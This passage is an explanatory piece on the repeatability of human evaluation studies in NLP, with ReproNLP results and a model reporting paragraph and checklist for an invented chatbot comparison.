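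Across the rounds from 2023 to 2025, the average was 16.35 for 11 experiments in which judges compared texts and 23.06 for ten in which they assessed each text on its own. The medians, however, were slightly higher for comparisons (20.5) than for single texts (18.2). Two very unstable experiments raised the average for single texts, which would be 14.5 without them. One was the study of scientific definitions, and the other asked four judges to rate informativeness.

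This measure is also a poor guide to whether a repeat found the same winner. In the study of two summarisers, the repeat that confirmed the original winner had a variation of 43 against the original, mostly because of the extra ties, while the repeat that reversed the winner had a variation of only 23.

Results seem to be more repeatable with more judges. In 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven judges, the variation was below 23. The two worst results came from experiments that asked people to count things, such as repetitions in a text. The two most repeatable studies in the 2025 round were comparisons, but they also had more judges than the others, so comparison alone may not explain their repeatability.

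These results come from the small share of studies that labs could repeat at all. Studies with worse documentation may have less stable results, but this is hard to check.

### A paragraph that covers the essentials

Most of the missing details would fit in a short paragraph. Here is an example for an invented study of two chatbots, A and B:

> Sixty English-speaking Prolific workers, paid £12 an hour, answered "Which reply is more helpful?" (A, tie, B) for 400 randomly drawn prompts. Three workers judged each prompt, with system names hidden and the replies put in a new random order for every judgement. The planned 1,200 judgements gave 80% power to detect a 56% win rate with ties excluded. Under a rule set in advance, the analysis excludes six further workers who missed more than two of ten known-answer pairs. System A had 560 wins, 180 ties and 460 losses, a win rate of 54.2% when each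 tie counts as half a win (95% interval 50.9% to 57.5%, p = 0.01, bootstrap resampling whole prompts). Including the six excluded workers gives 53.8%. Raw agreement was 54%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) with ties scored midway between A and B. The instructions, prompts, replies and individual answers are online.

Each part answers a question that a careful reader might ask:

| Part | What a reader can check |
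|---|---|
| Wording and possible answers | What "better" meant, and whether judges could call a tie |
| Order and hidden names | Whether position or a system's reputation could explain the lead |
| Judges and pay | Whether the judges resemble the intended users, and how to recruit a similar group |
| Planned size | Whether the study could detect a difference worth knowing about |
| Exclusions | Whether the screening created the lead |
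| Wins, ties and losses | The win rate under any treatment of ties: here 46.7% with ties in the total and 54.9% with ties dropped |
| Agreement and its interval | Whether judges tended to prefer the same reply, and how precisely the study measured this |
| Test and unit of analysis | Whether the p-value and interval allow for several judgements of the same prompt |

Readers can check whether the numbers are consistent. If all 1,200 judgements were independent, the interval for the win rate would run from 51.6% to 56.8%. With three judges per prompt and a correlation of 0.30 between their answers, it should be √1.6 = 1.26 times as wide, which gives the 50.9% to 57.5% in the paragraph. Someone who suspects that a few workers' habits drove the result can also group the individual answers by worker.

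By this standard, the DialoGPT paper reports the wording, answer scale and counts well, but it does not report agreement between judges, the total number of judges or a significance test that allows for clustering.

A one-paragraph description of a study is too short for another lab to repeat it. Researchers can record the remaining details in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard form that can be attached to a paper. It records the number of judges, the possible answers, whether judges compare texts or assess them one at a time, and exactly which quality they judge. Belz and colleagues asked the labs in ReproNLP to fill one in for each repeat, which made it possible to compare the designs afterwards.

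A complete description can still contain mistakes. In a model paragraph about their own survey, Mei and colleagues report 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. If researchers publish the individual answers, readers can recalculate the figures.
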